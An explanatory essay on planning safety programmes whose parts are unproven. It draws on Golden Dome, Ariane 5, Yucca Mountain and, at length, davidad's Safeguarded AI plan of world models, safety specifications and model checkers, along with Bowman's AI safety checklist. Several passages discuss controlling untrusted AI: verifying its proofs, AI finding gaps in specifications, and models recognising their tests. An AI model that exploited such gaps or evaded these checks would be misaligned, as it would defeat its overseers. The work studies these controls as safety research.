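# Planning safety programmes in stages when their parts are not yet proven

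## What it means for a safety measure to be unproven

Some programmes meant to prevent a disaster depend on parts that nobody has yet shown to work. One example is Golden Dome, the missile defence that the United States began planning in January 2025. The executive order behind it calls for orbital interceptors, satellites that would ram a ballistic missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads or decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) traces the idea to an Air Force programme of 1961, but no country has publicly shown that such a weapon can hit a missile. In October 2026 China fired a projectile from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, the first publicly known attempt of its kind, but it is unclear whether the projectile hit, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources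 say* (The Korea Times, 2026). The US Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to twelve companies for prototypes. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) lists first flights in 2027, a final test against a missile in 2029 and purchases from 2030, with stages in between that work roughly as gates, where a programme must pass a test before it can continue.

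A safety programme is an organised effort to build and put in place measures that prevent or limit a serious harm. Its components are the parts that each have their own job and can fail independently. In Golden Dome they include the satellites that detect a launch, the links that relay the missile's path, and the interceptors; in other programmes a component may be a method, an institution or an agreement. A component is demonstrated when testing or use has shown that it does its job in conditions close enough to those in which people will rely on it. A fallback is what the programme does instead if a component fails.

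General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, told lawmakers that its orbital boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if they are too expensive, Defense One (2026) reported. The fallback would be a system without them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that its notional version of Golden Dome would cost $448 billion over 20 years without the orbital interceptors, compared with $1.2 trillion with them. The cheaper version would fall short of the executive order's requirements.

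Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "demonstrated". In June 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that Golden Dome's first milestone test had been a "full mission success". That test used directed energy against drones and cruise missiles (NDTV Profit, *What Is Golden Dome?*, 2026), so it provides no evidence about an interceptor in orbit. A hit in 2029 would provide evidence about only part of the interceptor's job. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that covering every point on Earth with an average of two interceptors would take about 1,900 of them. The Congressional Budget Office's figure for stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together is around 7,800. Lair and his co-authors add that Russia and China could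 easily field effective countermeasures. One hit on one missile that takes no evasive measures would not show whether the system could provide that coverage, stop ten missiles at once or overcome countermeasures.

Officials use the word more loosely. Space Systems Command, which is responsible for the Space Force's interceptor programme, wants the programme to "demonstrate capability" by 2028, while the Pentagon's own plan for Golden Dome reportedly includes only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of that year.

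### NASA's readiness scale

Engineers have a standard scale for grading how mature a technology is, called technology readiness levels (TRLs). According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989. The current nine-level scale dates from the 1990s, and other agencies and much of industry have since adopted it, some with their own wording.

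NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out the evidence each level requires. At level 3, proof of concept, a team has analysis and laboratory results that confirm its predictions about the key parameters, but it does not need anything resembling the final device. By level 6, it has built a high-fidelity prototype, addressed the critical scaling problems and run the prototype in a relevant environment, with results that match the predictions. Software at this level must handle realistic, full-scale problems. Level 9 requires the finished product to have worked in an actual mission and the results to be documented.

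The table is slightly inconsistent about level 6. Its heading refers to an "operational" environment, but the description beside it refers to a "relevant" one. The difference is important because an operational environment is the real place of use, whereas a relevant one reproduces the features of that place that somebody judged important. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, acknowledges that an environment relevant to one application may not be relevant to another, and that assessors will have to use judgement.

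The same appendix treats a TRL as a performance history, a record of what people have demonstrated and under what conditions. If a proven system, even one rated 9, goes into a new design or environment, its rating drops to 5, at least at first, and recovers only when analysis or further testing shows that the new setting is close enough to the old. A system also rates no higher than its lowest-rated part, and if the parts have never run as a unit, it rates lower than they do, by an amount that senior engineers have to judge. A component is therefore demonstrated only for a particular job, in particular conditions, and joined to particular other parts.

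### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The main computer uses these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The inertial reference system's design, and its software in particular, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

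Part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 the engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that a countdown halted at the last moment could restart without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, and the Board presumed they did so because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

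While it ran, this function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow in such conversions and guarded four of them. They left the other three unguarded because the computer had a workload limit of 80 per cent and because they reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The margin existed on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

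Nearly 37 seconds into the sequence, the number overflowed and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software exception. The active unit, which had identical hardware and software, did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer treated the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data, so it swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned too sharply into the airflow and broke apart.

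Engineers tested the unit in environmental conditions harsher than any they expected on Ariane 5. But they never ran it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Simulations of the whole flight could have filled this gap, but the engineers reversed an earlier plan and replaced the two real units with software models, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. After the crash, investigators ran the unit's software on the ground with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The European Space Agency's summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), called the tests "not sufficiently representative".

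By the definition given earlier, the unit was demonstrated on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5, and NASA's rule would have lowered its rating from 9 to 5 when it changed rockets. Someone can find a changed condition after any failure, but here the project already had the trajectory data before flight 501, and the Board judged that a feasible ground test would have exposed the fault. The definition can still be read too strictly, because no two uses share all their conditions and requiring an exact match would leave nothing demonstrated. The Board accepted that teams must sometimes use simulators in place of real equipment, provided they first check carefully that earlier tests have covered what is needed. Anyone who claims that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones must defend that claim beforehand, by listing what is new about the intended use and giving a test or a reason for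 each item.

### Unproven, unreliable, unjoined, untestable

People call a component "unproven" in several different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless in another. The orbital interceptor is unproven in the strict sense. Nobody outside a classified programme, and perhaps nobody at all, knows whether it can do its job, so it needs a realistic test.

Suppose instead that tests had shown the interceptor to hit half the time. It would then be proven but unreliable, and the remedy would be to buy more. Two independent shots give a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.5²) of at least one hit, and three give 87.5 per cent. Harrison's average of two interceptors similarly allows for the first one missing. But the calculation holds only if the misses are independent, and misses caused by a shared design error are not. Ariane 5 carried two reference units to guard against random hardware faults,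 but the second gave no protection against a software error common to both. Likewise, if an interceptor's sensor cannot distinguish a missile's body from its exhaust, further shots will miss for the same reason.

A safety measure can also be unproven because its parts, though each proven, have never run together. Scoles reports that much of the technology for the rest of Golden Dome already exists in pieces or inside other defence programmes, but still needs to be linked and scaled up. Testing each piece again by itself would add little, because the doubt is about what passes between the pieces. Ariane 5 had this kind of problem when its main computer steered using error data from another unit.

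Finally, some components are impossible to test fully in advance. Physical limits are one cause, though they often rule out only some tests. No test bench could subject the Ariane unit to the full accelerations of flight, but engineers could have fed it simulated signals. A defence against a full-scale attack by an opponent who has studied it is harder to test, because no exercise includes that opponent's real decisions. When a step cannot be rehearsed, confidence in it has to come from indirect evidence, even if more money is available for testing.

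Someone must still decide whether to go ahead. In several industries, including nuclear power and aviation, developers support that decision with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold.

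Flight 501's scope problem was already present in the specification for its reference unit, which listed no limits on the unit's use. The Board thought a declaration of such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. The burden of proof also matters. In a safety case, the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Similarly, the Board wanted engineers to presume software faulty until the best available methods showed it to be correct. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024. In a programme for such systems, the unproven component may be the method that was supposed to supply the evidence.

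### Deadlines and silence

Ordinary development can usually wait for proof. The chevron, a NASA success story, is a saw-toothed edge on jet engine nozzles that reduces noise. It went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which Fay Collier, who managed NASA's Environmentally Responsible Aviation Project, called "almost meteoric". If it had taken twelve years, the delay would have prolonged the noise around airports.

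Some dangers come with a fixed date. On 27 December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres across, and soon put the chance that it would strike Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1 per cent. The figure later rose to around 3 per cent. Planners had almost exactly eight years from the discovery to design a mission, launch it and reach the asteroid, hardly more than the chevron needed. Further observations had ruled out an Earth impact by March 2025, according to ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon*. The planetary scientist Patrick Michel said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025) that a mission to deflect or destroy it had been "not infeasible" but would have allowed no error. Some of the methods were also not ready. NASA's DART spacecraft had nudged one asteroid off its course in 2022,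 but nobody has ever tried to break one apart by hitting it, according to Gizmodo's *An Asteroid Could Smash Into the Moon in 2032*. Fixed dates like this push planners towards concurrency, which means building or fielding a system while still developing a component it needs.

Safety programmes also get less feedback. Engineers can tell on the first flight if a nozzle fails to cut noise. But because satellites gradually fall out of orbit, the United States could buy several generations of orbiting interceptors without ever firing one at a hostile missile. Level 9 on NASA's scale requires success in an actual mission, which for a missile defence means stopping an attack. The Ariane engineers learned of their mistake 37 seconds into a first flight, and within seven weeks an inquiry had found the cause and told them what to fix. People relying on an interceptor with a comparable fault might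 not learn of it until a missile got through.

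## One programme from first hypotheses to revision: Safeguarded AI, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 the researcher David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed a plan for AI safety in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Nobody had shown that the plan's main components could work at anything like the required scale. He listed the hypotheses behind it and argued that if one of them was false, people would find out before they relied on the finished system. If he was right, the plan would avoid the kind of fault that might go unnoticed in an orbital interceptor until a missile got through. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, later hired Dalrymple to run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on the idea.

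Dalrymple worried about what he calls the acute risk period, the years in which somebody may build AI more capable than people before anyone knows how to make it safe. He wanted a powerful AI system that could end that period, for instance by defending against dangerous AI built elsewhere, without creating catastrophic risks of its own. In the comments under his post, he wrote that he would prefer AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but feared that work towards it would not succeed in time. He called his plan a compromise or, for optimists, a contingency plan.

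### How the architecture would work

Developers usually train one large neural network and then examine how it behaves. Dalrymple proposed separating three jobs: learning what the world is like and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. Kolly and Segerie discussed the design with him and then explained it for a wider audience in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023).

The first component is a world model, a mathematical description of the parts of the world that matter for the task. AI systems would draft it from data and scientific papers, and human experts would check it piece by piece, as programmers review each other's code. The model would cover several scales. If a robot is running a chemistry experiment, the model needs enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but it can usually ignore the molecules in a room with no experiment.

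Dalrymple wanted the model to be "infra-Bayesian". An ordinary Bayesian model gives each outcome a single probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian one keeps a set of probability distributions for cases where nobody can justify a single number. Suppose experts agree only that an action has between a 1 and a 4 per cent chance of starting a fire, and the highest acceptable chance is 3 per cent. A planner using the midpoint, 2.5 per cent, would go ahead. An infra-Bayesian planner would reject the action, because the risk must stay within the limit under every distribution in the set, including the worst. The hope is that a wide enough set will contain a distribution close to reality.

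The second component is a safety specification, which states in the language of the world model what must not happen. AI systems would help people translate their wishes into that language. Other AI systems would search for scenarios that satisfy the specification but that people would strongly disapprove of, so that the drafters could rule them out. Most entries would be prohibitions, and Dalrymple hoped to express many of them as rules against crossing boundaries, such as that of a person's body. He said such rules could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. When stakeholders want different things, a bargaining algorithm would choose one of the candidate policies, and the stakeholders would then decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to deploy it.

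A policy here is a trained decision rule that turns observations into actions. Developers would train it in the simulated world by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Before anyone used the policy, a program called a model checker would have to prove that it met the specification in every version of the world that the model allowed, up to the agreed probability. Finding the proof might take a very capable AI that nobody has reason to trust, but a much simpler program that humans can verify could check it. A faulty or dishonest AI could waste computing time, but it could not make the simpler program accept a false proof.

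Finally, deployment would have a time limit. The top-level policy would delegate tasks to narrower agents, whose reward would turn negative if they ran past their deadline. Dalrymple at first thought the top-level policy might run for decades, but in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* he put the upper limit at days, with human operators deciding each time whether to redeploy. Kolly and Segerie gave the example of a week for that policy and a minute for the agents below it.

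### The four hypotheses

davidad's post gives each hypothesis a name and a fairly exact statement. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that developers can feasibly train an infra-Bayesian world model that only describes and predicts, and that captures enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. A group of humans must also fully understand this model, in the sense in which people understand existing science.

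Dalrymple thought that building the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. He also thought it could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the model checker would be cautious enough to avoid exotic experiments. Kolly and Segerie wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had run an infra-Bayesian simulation of any size. They also reported an estimate by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop the theory, that only three people in the world fully understood her main series of posts on it. This is a problem because large teams of experts are supposed to review the model. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* doubted that anyone could model societies, ecosystems or markets faithfully over long periods.

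The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the specification. It holds that humans can understand some set of features of finite trajectories (possible courses of events) in the world model, each with a value of zero or below. According to the hypothesis, if all these features stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. It also holds that technologies within the reach of science can, with high probability, keep the features at zero. Dalrymple's comparison was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. *Safety First*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the idea is attractive because preventing actively harmful outcomes may be easier than making sure that AI brings about good ones. Joe Collman objected to Dalrymple that most ways of avoiding what the specification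 defines as a catastrophe might still be highly undesirable.

According to the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, it could become feasible to train policies by reinforcement learning so that a model checker can put high-confidence bounds on their performance, relative to the world model and the safety specification. The checker must be symbolic, infra-Bayesian and formally verified. Highly capable AI may guide its search, provided that this affects only how much computation is needed and never whether the result is correct. All of this must also become feasible soon enough that switching to the strategy would be a strong improvement for every member of a coalition big enough to carry it out, so the hypothesis could be false even if the mathematics worked.

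Kolly and Segerie reported rapid technical progress. The best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but for agents trained by reinforcement learning they still worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well. He thought AI would have to guide the search for proofs, and that this depended on a good language for world models. He considered that language the hard part and wanted to tackle it first.

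The last of the four, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, is that developers can put time limits on reinforcement learning so that high-performing agents avoid lock-in, which means fixing the future in ways that outlast the limit. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this. Collman asked whether putting a time limit on an agent's objectives would also remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. For example, a policy that switches itself off on Friday may have started something that does harm on Saturday.

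### A flop or a catastrophe

Dalrymple wrote that the plan would work if the hypotheses were true. If any of them failed, he expected the failure to be detectable before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is a strong claim, and more convincing for some hypotheses than for others.

It is most convincing for model checking. If the checker cannot find a proof, nobody deploys the policy. Similarly, Dalrymple later wrote that the most likely failure was paralysis, in which the constraints are so tight that the AI system does nothing. Operators would notice that quickly.

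A wrong world model or an incomplete specification could be much harder to notice. A proof covers only the world as modelled and the harms that somebody wrote down, so it could go through even if the drafters and reviewers had all overlooked the same danger. The Ariane 5 engineers made this kind of mistake when they left the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for its reference unit. Dalrymple planned for this problem with the wide set of models, the human review and the AI systems that search for gaps. But an early commenter on his post, who had summarised part of the plan and discussed it with him, noted that any AI able to find the required policy would also put adversarial pressure on the theorem, meaning it might find gaps that the reviewers had missed. The claim therefore holds for these two hypotheses only if the search for gaps is at least as good as the search for policies,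 which is unproven.

Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year while the work went on, even if the plan then failed. The plan could fail quickly if the companies did not all agree, or if highly capable AI arrived early. Still, Kolly and Segerie thought that its failure would at least not destroy the world through an AI race. davidad gave the plan only about a 30 per cent chance of working in time and added that he would love humanity to have a more feasible one.

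### The roadmap of 2023

Kolly and Segerie's explanation ended with a roadmap, in an annex that Dalrymple largely wrote. The roadmap assumed that everything would go as fast as possible.

| Stage | Planned date | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third quarter of 2023 | Academic research and proof-of-concept experiments |
| 2 | Fourth quarter of 2023 | First projects inside AI companies |
| 3 | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal arrangement in which the companies agree to invest more in the architecture |
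| 4 | Credibly under way by 2029, with planning from 2024 | An international consortium to build it |

Dalrymple considered stage 3 the critical one. It required a public position paper with famous signatories, introductions to chief executives, and a precise request to put to them.

The experiments in stage 1 were small enough for interns. In one, researchers would take existing models written in PRISM, a formal language for describing systems that involve chance, and have a language model describe each one in English. They would then train the language model on the same pairs in reverse, to turn English descriptions into formal models.

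Another proposed experiment addressed the model checker. Existing solvers rely on hand-written rules of thumb to decide where to search next. Researchers would record what those rules did on a wide range of problems, train a language model to imitate them, and replace the rules with the model. They would then train the model further by rewarding it for solving problems quickly. If the solver could then handle much larger problems, that would be direct evidence for the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis.

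The third was "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a simple game world in which researchers would try out the theory of uncertainty before applying it to electricity grids. Meanwhile, mathematicians would work on the general language for world models. Kolly and Segerie thought it crucial to find out, before going far into the plan, whether infra-Bayesian simulation was practical and whether such a flexible language could exist, since researchers could study both questions without the other components.

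### The ARIA programme

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out ARIA's version, which had a much narrower aim than ending the acute risk period. Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one limited domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, by the end of the programme. The central idea was now a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system operate only after checking that it will stay within agreed limits.

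Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection he expected from sceptics. The first objection was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. In response, the Scaffolding teams would build the modelling language, the proof checker and the software for using them. The second was that provably safe AI could not compete economically, so the Machine Learning team would train a controller for a complex system, in simulation, with verified limits on the probability of harm and better performance than uncertified rivals. The third was that nobody would use such AI even if it existed, so the work in Applications would include getting an organisation to run it in production.

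Dalrymple argued that any one of these demonstrations would be valuable, and that all three together would reveal a viable path to safe transformative AI. He was unsure that AI could find strict proofs, so the programme would explore a weaker kind of certificate in parallel. These certificates would be based on randomised calculations that get closer to the right answer the longer they run.

He originally planned to open the applications area last. After feedback that the programme should find out sooner whether its tools could be applied, he moved a small first phase of that area to second place, just after the mathematical theory. Its teams could then tell the other teams what users needed. However, he wanted early applications involving phenomena that scientists already understood, could measure well and could predict in principle. That is a sensible way to get a first success, but it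 avoids much of the doubt about Scientific Sufficiency, which concerns whether people can model the parts of the world they understand less well.

The demonstrations were also meant to change governments' and companies' expectations. In a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple assumed that they currently expect the safe route to take 30 years of research and to earn 3 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime. A successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make cooperation a rational choice in the model. The numbers are assumptions, but they illustrate how a programme about power grids and supply chains could matter for AI risk, by making governments and companies more willing to wait for the safe route.

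### The missing prototypes

Critics had been asking for a small working example since the first post. The commenter who raised the problem of adversarial pressure thought most of the difficulty lay in the set of world models. The set has to be wide enough that every harmful policy fails in at least one model, yet narrow enough that some useful policy passes in all. The commenter argued that if this was possible for the real world, it should also be possible in a minimal toy case where anyone could see it working. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. Another commenter called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with worlds much simpler than ours, and Dalrymple agreed with that too.

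Around the end of 2024, two people reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post as part of LessWrong's review of the previous year's posts. One of them, a sceptic who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple in person, observed that most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations. This reviewer wanted minimal prototypes aimed at the main points of disagreement, expected them to fail and thought it better to learn that early. The reviewer added that if Dalrymple expected the prototypes to succeed, building them would surprise many people. The reviewer's test case was a robot factory that AI systems could design and run with a proof of safety. The reviewer thought this implausible, but also close to the minimum that a useful AI should manage.

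The other reviewer, who had co-written the post, was much more sympathetic. This reviewer went through the roadmap stage by stage and found that Dalrymple had in effect jumped to stage 3. He had secured the money and published a position paper with prominent co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but most of stage 1 had not been done. A large team of mathematicians was still working on the modelling language, and nobody had done the experiment on search rules or built the Super Mario world. Language models had more or less learned to write PRISM models without any special effort. The reviewer found the lack of prototypes "concerning", because somebody should have built the toy by then if it was simple, and people needed to know if it was not. This was the main reason the reviewer gave for not recommending such approaches to policymakers.

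It may not have been clear what to build. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could mean, and said Kosoy could not guess either.

The critics have the better argument about Dalrymple's order of work. His best defence is that he considered the modelling language the hard part. A game written in an existing language would not show whether a new one could combine chemistry, power grids and human behaviour, and a team that built such a game might learn little about the component most likely to make the plan fail. But the toy that the early commenter wanted was meant to test whether a set of models can be strict and permissive enough at once. That question did not have to wait for a universal language, and the prototype would probably have cost little next to a £59 million budget. ARIA later invited proposals for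 small, self-contained versions of the workflow in video games.

### The change of course

The machine-learning area had two phases. According to ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In the second, one non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million to do the work. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

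Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop to appear soon in ordinary commercial models. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought he would more likely than not select nobody. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they did not just stop. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him until then that they could. In a call soon afterwards, the chief executive agreed to stop.

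By his account, the decision was prompted by a conversation, not by a stop rule (a result fixed in advance that ends or redirects the work). It was quick and probably sensible given the new information, and it saved £18 million for other uses. The episode also suggests that a funding process can easily continue after the person running it has lost confidence in its purpose.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. The first proof point Dalrymple had in mind was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist and by then its director, published a new thesis. *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the revision. AI is progressing quickly, and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. So the programme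 now aims to improve societal resilience by making software, hardware and infrastructure harder to attack or break.

Two technical areas remain, Tooling and Applications. Tooling is fully funded, while Applications still has money to allocate and begins with cybersecurity. Ammann's precedent for that work is HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. Such proofs take people more work as systems grow, and she hopes AI will remove that limit. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027.

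Both published reasons for the revision are events outside the programme, and neither Dalrymple nor Ammann reports that a component failed a test. The machine-learning area looked redundant because commercial AI was improving so quickly, and the gatekeeper lost much of its expected audience because international politics did not develop as the original thesis required. The revision also adds an assumption, because the tools now depend on AI models that other organisations build. Ammann acknowledges this by listing as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

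### What has been tested so far

None of the four hypotheses has had a decisive test. For Scientific Sufficiency, the roadmap scheduled the modelling language for 2023, but it was still an aim in Ammann's 2026 thesis. She describes what the toolkit should eventually do and gives no example of the complete workflow running, in a game or anywhere else. For Deontic Sufficiency, the programme has invited social scientists to study how groups can agree on acceptable risks. Such research would help people write a specification, but it would not establish that any specification is enough for existential safety.

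The evidence on Model-Checking Feasibility is mixed. Capable AI help with proofs is more plausible now that AI systems have become much better at writing code. Ammann cites one that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job she estimates at 2 to 17 weeks of human engineering. But the hypothesis also requires a coalition that would gain by switching in time, and that now looks less likely. The most direct test would have been a learned controller with verified safety limits that outperforms its rivals, but ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area that included it. The same area was also to train policies with safety guarantees over a limited period, which was the closest the programme came to examining the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis.

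The cybersecurity projects should produce firmer results. ARIA is asking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system. If the software withstands the attacks, that will support using AI to produce proofs about programs. It will be much weaker evidence about power grids or epidemics, because a program's code is an almost complete description of what engineers are verifying, and they have no comparable description of the outside world.

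## Planning as if each part will work

Under Dalrymple's plan, the Open Agency Architecture would work if four hypotheses held. This is one kind of assumed-success planning, which means planning later steps as if earlier, unproven components will work. Almost every long programme does some of it, but some forms are much more dangerous than others.

Dalrymple's version was a conditional plan, so it didn't require anyone to believe that its conditions would hold. He himself doubted that it would work in time.

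A success-oriented schedule leaves no time for a failed test. The 2023 roadmap for the same architecture came close to this, as it allowed only a quarter for its first experiments. Suppose a programme has four tests, one every six months, and that diagnosing a failure, repairing the fault and repeating the test adds nine months. The programme will take two years if nothing fails, nearly three if one test fails and three and a half if two do. When tests fail, managers with a fixed end date will be tempted to drop a later test, lower a pass mark or carry on with a faulty component.

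Credit in advance means counting a future measure as protection now. For example, a town might let people build on a flood plain because it intends to put up a barrier in 20 years. If the town never builds the barrier, it is worse off than if nobody had proposed one, because the houses are already there. A conditional plan can turn into credit in advance, even if its wording stays the same, once people start taking risks that only make sense if the conditions hold.

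### Working backward from success

It is hard to work out what a programme needs without imagining that it has succeeded. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, imagined such a success in *The Checklist* (2024), his personal view of what Anthropic or a similar developer must accomplish for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well.

Bowman began with assumptions that he considered uncertain but plausible enough to plan around. He assumed that human-level AI is possible, will probably arrive this decade, and can be surpassed. It could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. He also assumed that careless use of powerful systems could be extraordinarily destructive, that many of them will be able to pursue goals on their own for long stretches, and that steering them takes real effort,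 which grows with their ability.

The checklist has three chapters. In the first, "Preparation", AI cannot yet replace people in all the jobs they can do remotely. In the second, AI can replace them but is not dramatically superhuman, and it does much of the safety research. In the third, it is broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no tasks for that chapter "because we hope not to have any". He thinks that if developers have not solved the main safety problems by then, they are unlikely to recover from a major error.

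Bowman bases much of the first chapter on what the second will require. To release a model with near-human autonomy, Anthropic would need a safety case. Bowman therefore wants the company to keep a few detailed draft safety cases now, for situations it could plausibly face, and to rank research projects by how likely they are to supply evidence for one. The drafts would need evidence, for instance, that safeguards withstand expert attack and that tests still work on a model that can recognise them. Anthropic had bet heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to provide some of the strongest evidence. Bowman thought complete success there unlikely, so he listed other research that could supply the missing evidence.

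Working backward also shows how the parts depend on each other. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can disable even good safeguards, so the safety case has to include protection against theft. Some work also has to start before anyone can show that it is needed. Good tests for dangerous abilities take many attempts to develop, so Bowman wants developers to have strong tests for the next level of risk by the time their models reach the current one.

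People who expect a plan to fail can still want it written down. In 2022 OpenAI published its approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote up his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, disagreed with the approach, which Bensinger summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported its publication. Writing a plan forces an organisation to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and work out what to change when new information arrives. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan at all, though a commenter thought it more likely that they had no agreed or written one. Bowman's checklist appeared less than two years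 later and partly meets MIRI's challenge, although he stresses that nothing in it is a firm commitment by Anthropic.

Working backward can show that a component is necessary and what it must do, but it provides no evidence that anyone can build it. Bowman says, for example, that before the third chapter developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core problems of alignment, or reached an almost equally difficult goal that rules out a catastrophic loss of control. A commenter on the checklist complained that he named no concrete research bets that might achieve this, and suspected that few plausible ones existed.

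### The drip shields at Yucca Mountain

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in the Nevada desert where the US Department of Energy planned to bury spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. In June 2008 the department asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to build the repository. The design included drip shields, five-ton titanium-alloy covers that would keep seeping water off the waste canisters. The Nevada Appeal reported in 2008 that the state of Nevada, which opposed the project, counted 11,500 shields. The Las Vegas Sun put their cost at $6 billion. The department planned to put the waste in first and install the shields about a century later, before closing the repository in about 2117.

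Gilinsky (2014), in *Yucca Mountain redux*, argued that nobody was likely to install the drip shields. He expected parts of the tunnels to have collapsed after a hundred years. Workers would have to clear the rubble by remote control and run a railway through the dust and radiation, so that robots, which nobody had designed, could place the shields end to end in a continuous cover. Congress would also have to provide an enormous sum for waste that the public had long forgotten. Gilinsky calculated from the department's own corrosion data that, without the shields, dripping water would corrode the canisters in about 1,000 years.

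That figure suggests that installing the shields late was not absurd in itself, since a delay of 100 years would use up only a small part of the canisters' life. The mistake was to count the shields as if their installation were certain. Nevada asked for a simple check, a calculation of the radiation dose to the public without the shields. Cortez Masto (2009), then the state's attorney general, complained to the NRC that its staff had only promised to consider the matter. She enclosed a letter from Nevada's nuclear agency, which said two of the department's own documents from 2007 showed that without the shields the average dose would exceed the limit of 15 millirem a year that applied for the first 10,000 years. That would have disqualified the project. Gilinsky says the department considered such calculations irrelevant because the NRC could not disregard a "sister agency's" promise to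 install the shields.

These critics were not independent of each other. Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, was working for Nevada and had drafted one of the agency's letters. But their request was reasonable whatever their motives, and the department had apparently already run a version of the calculation.

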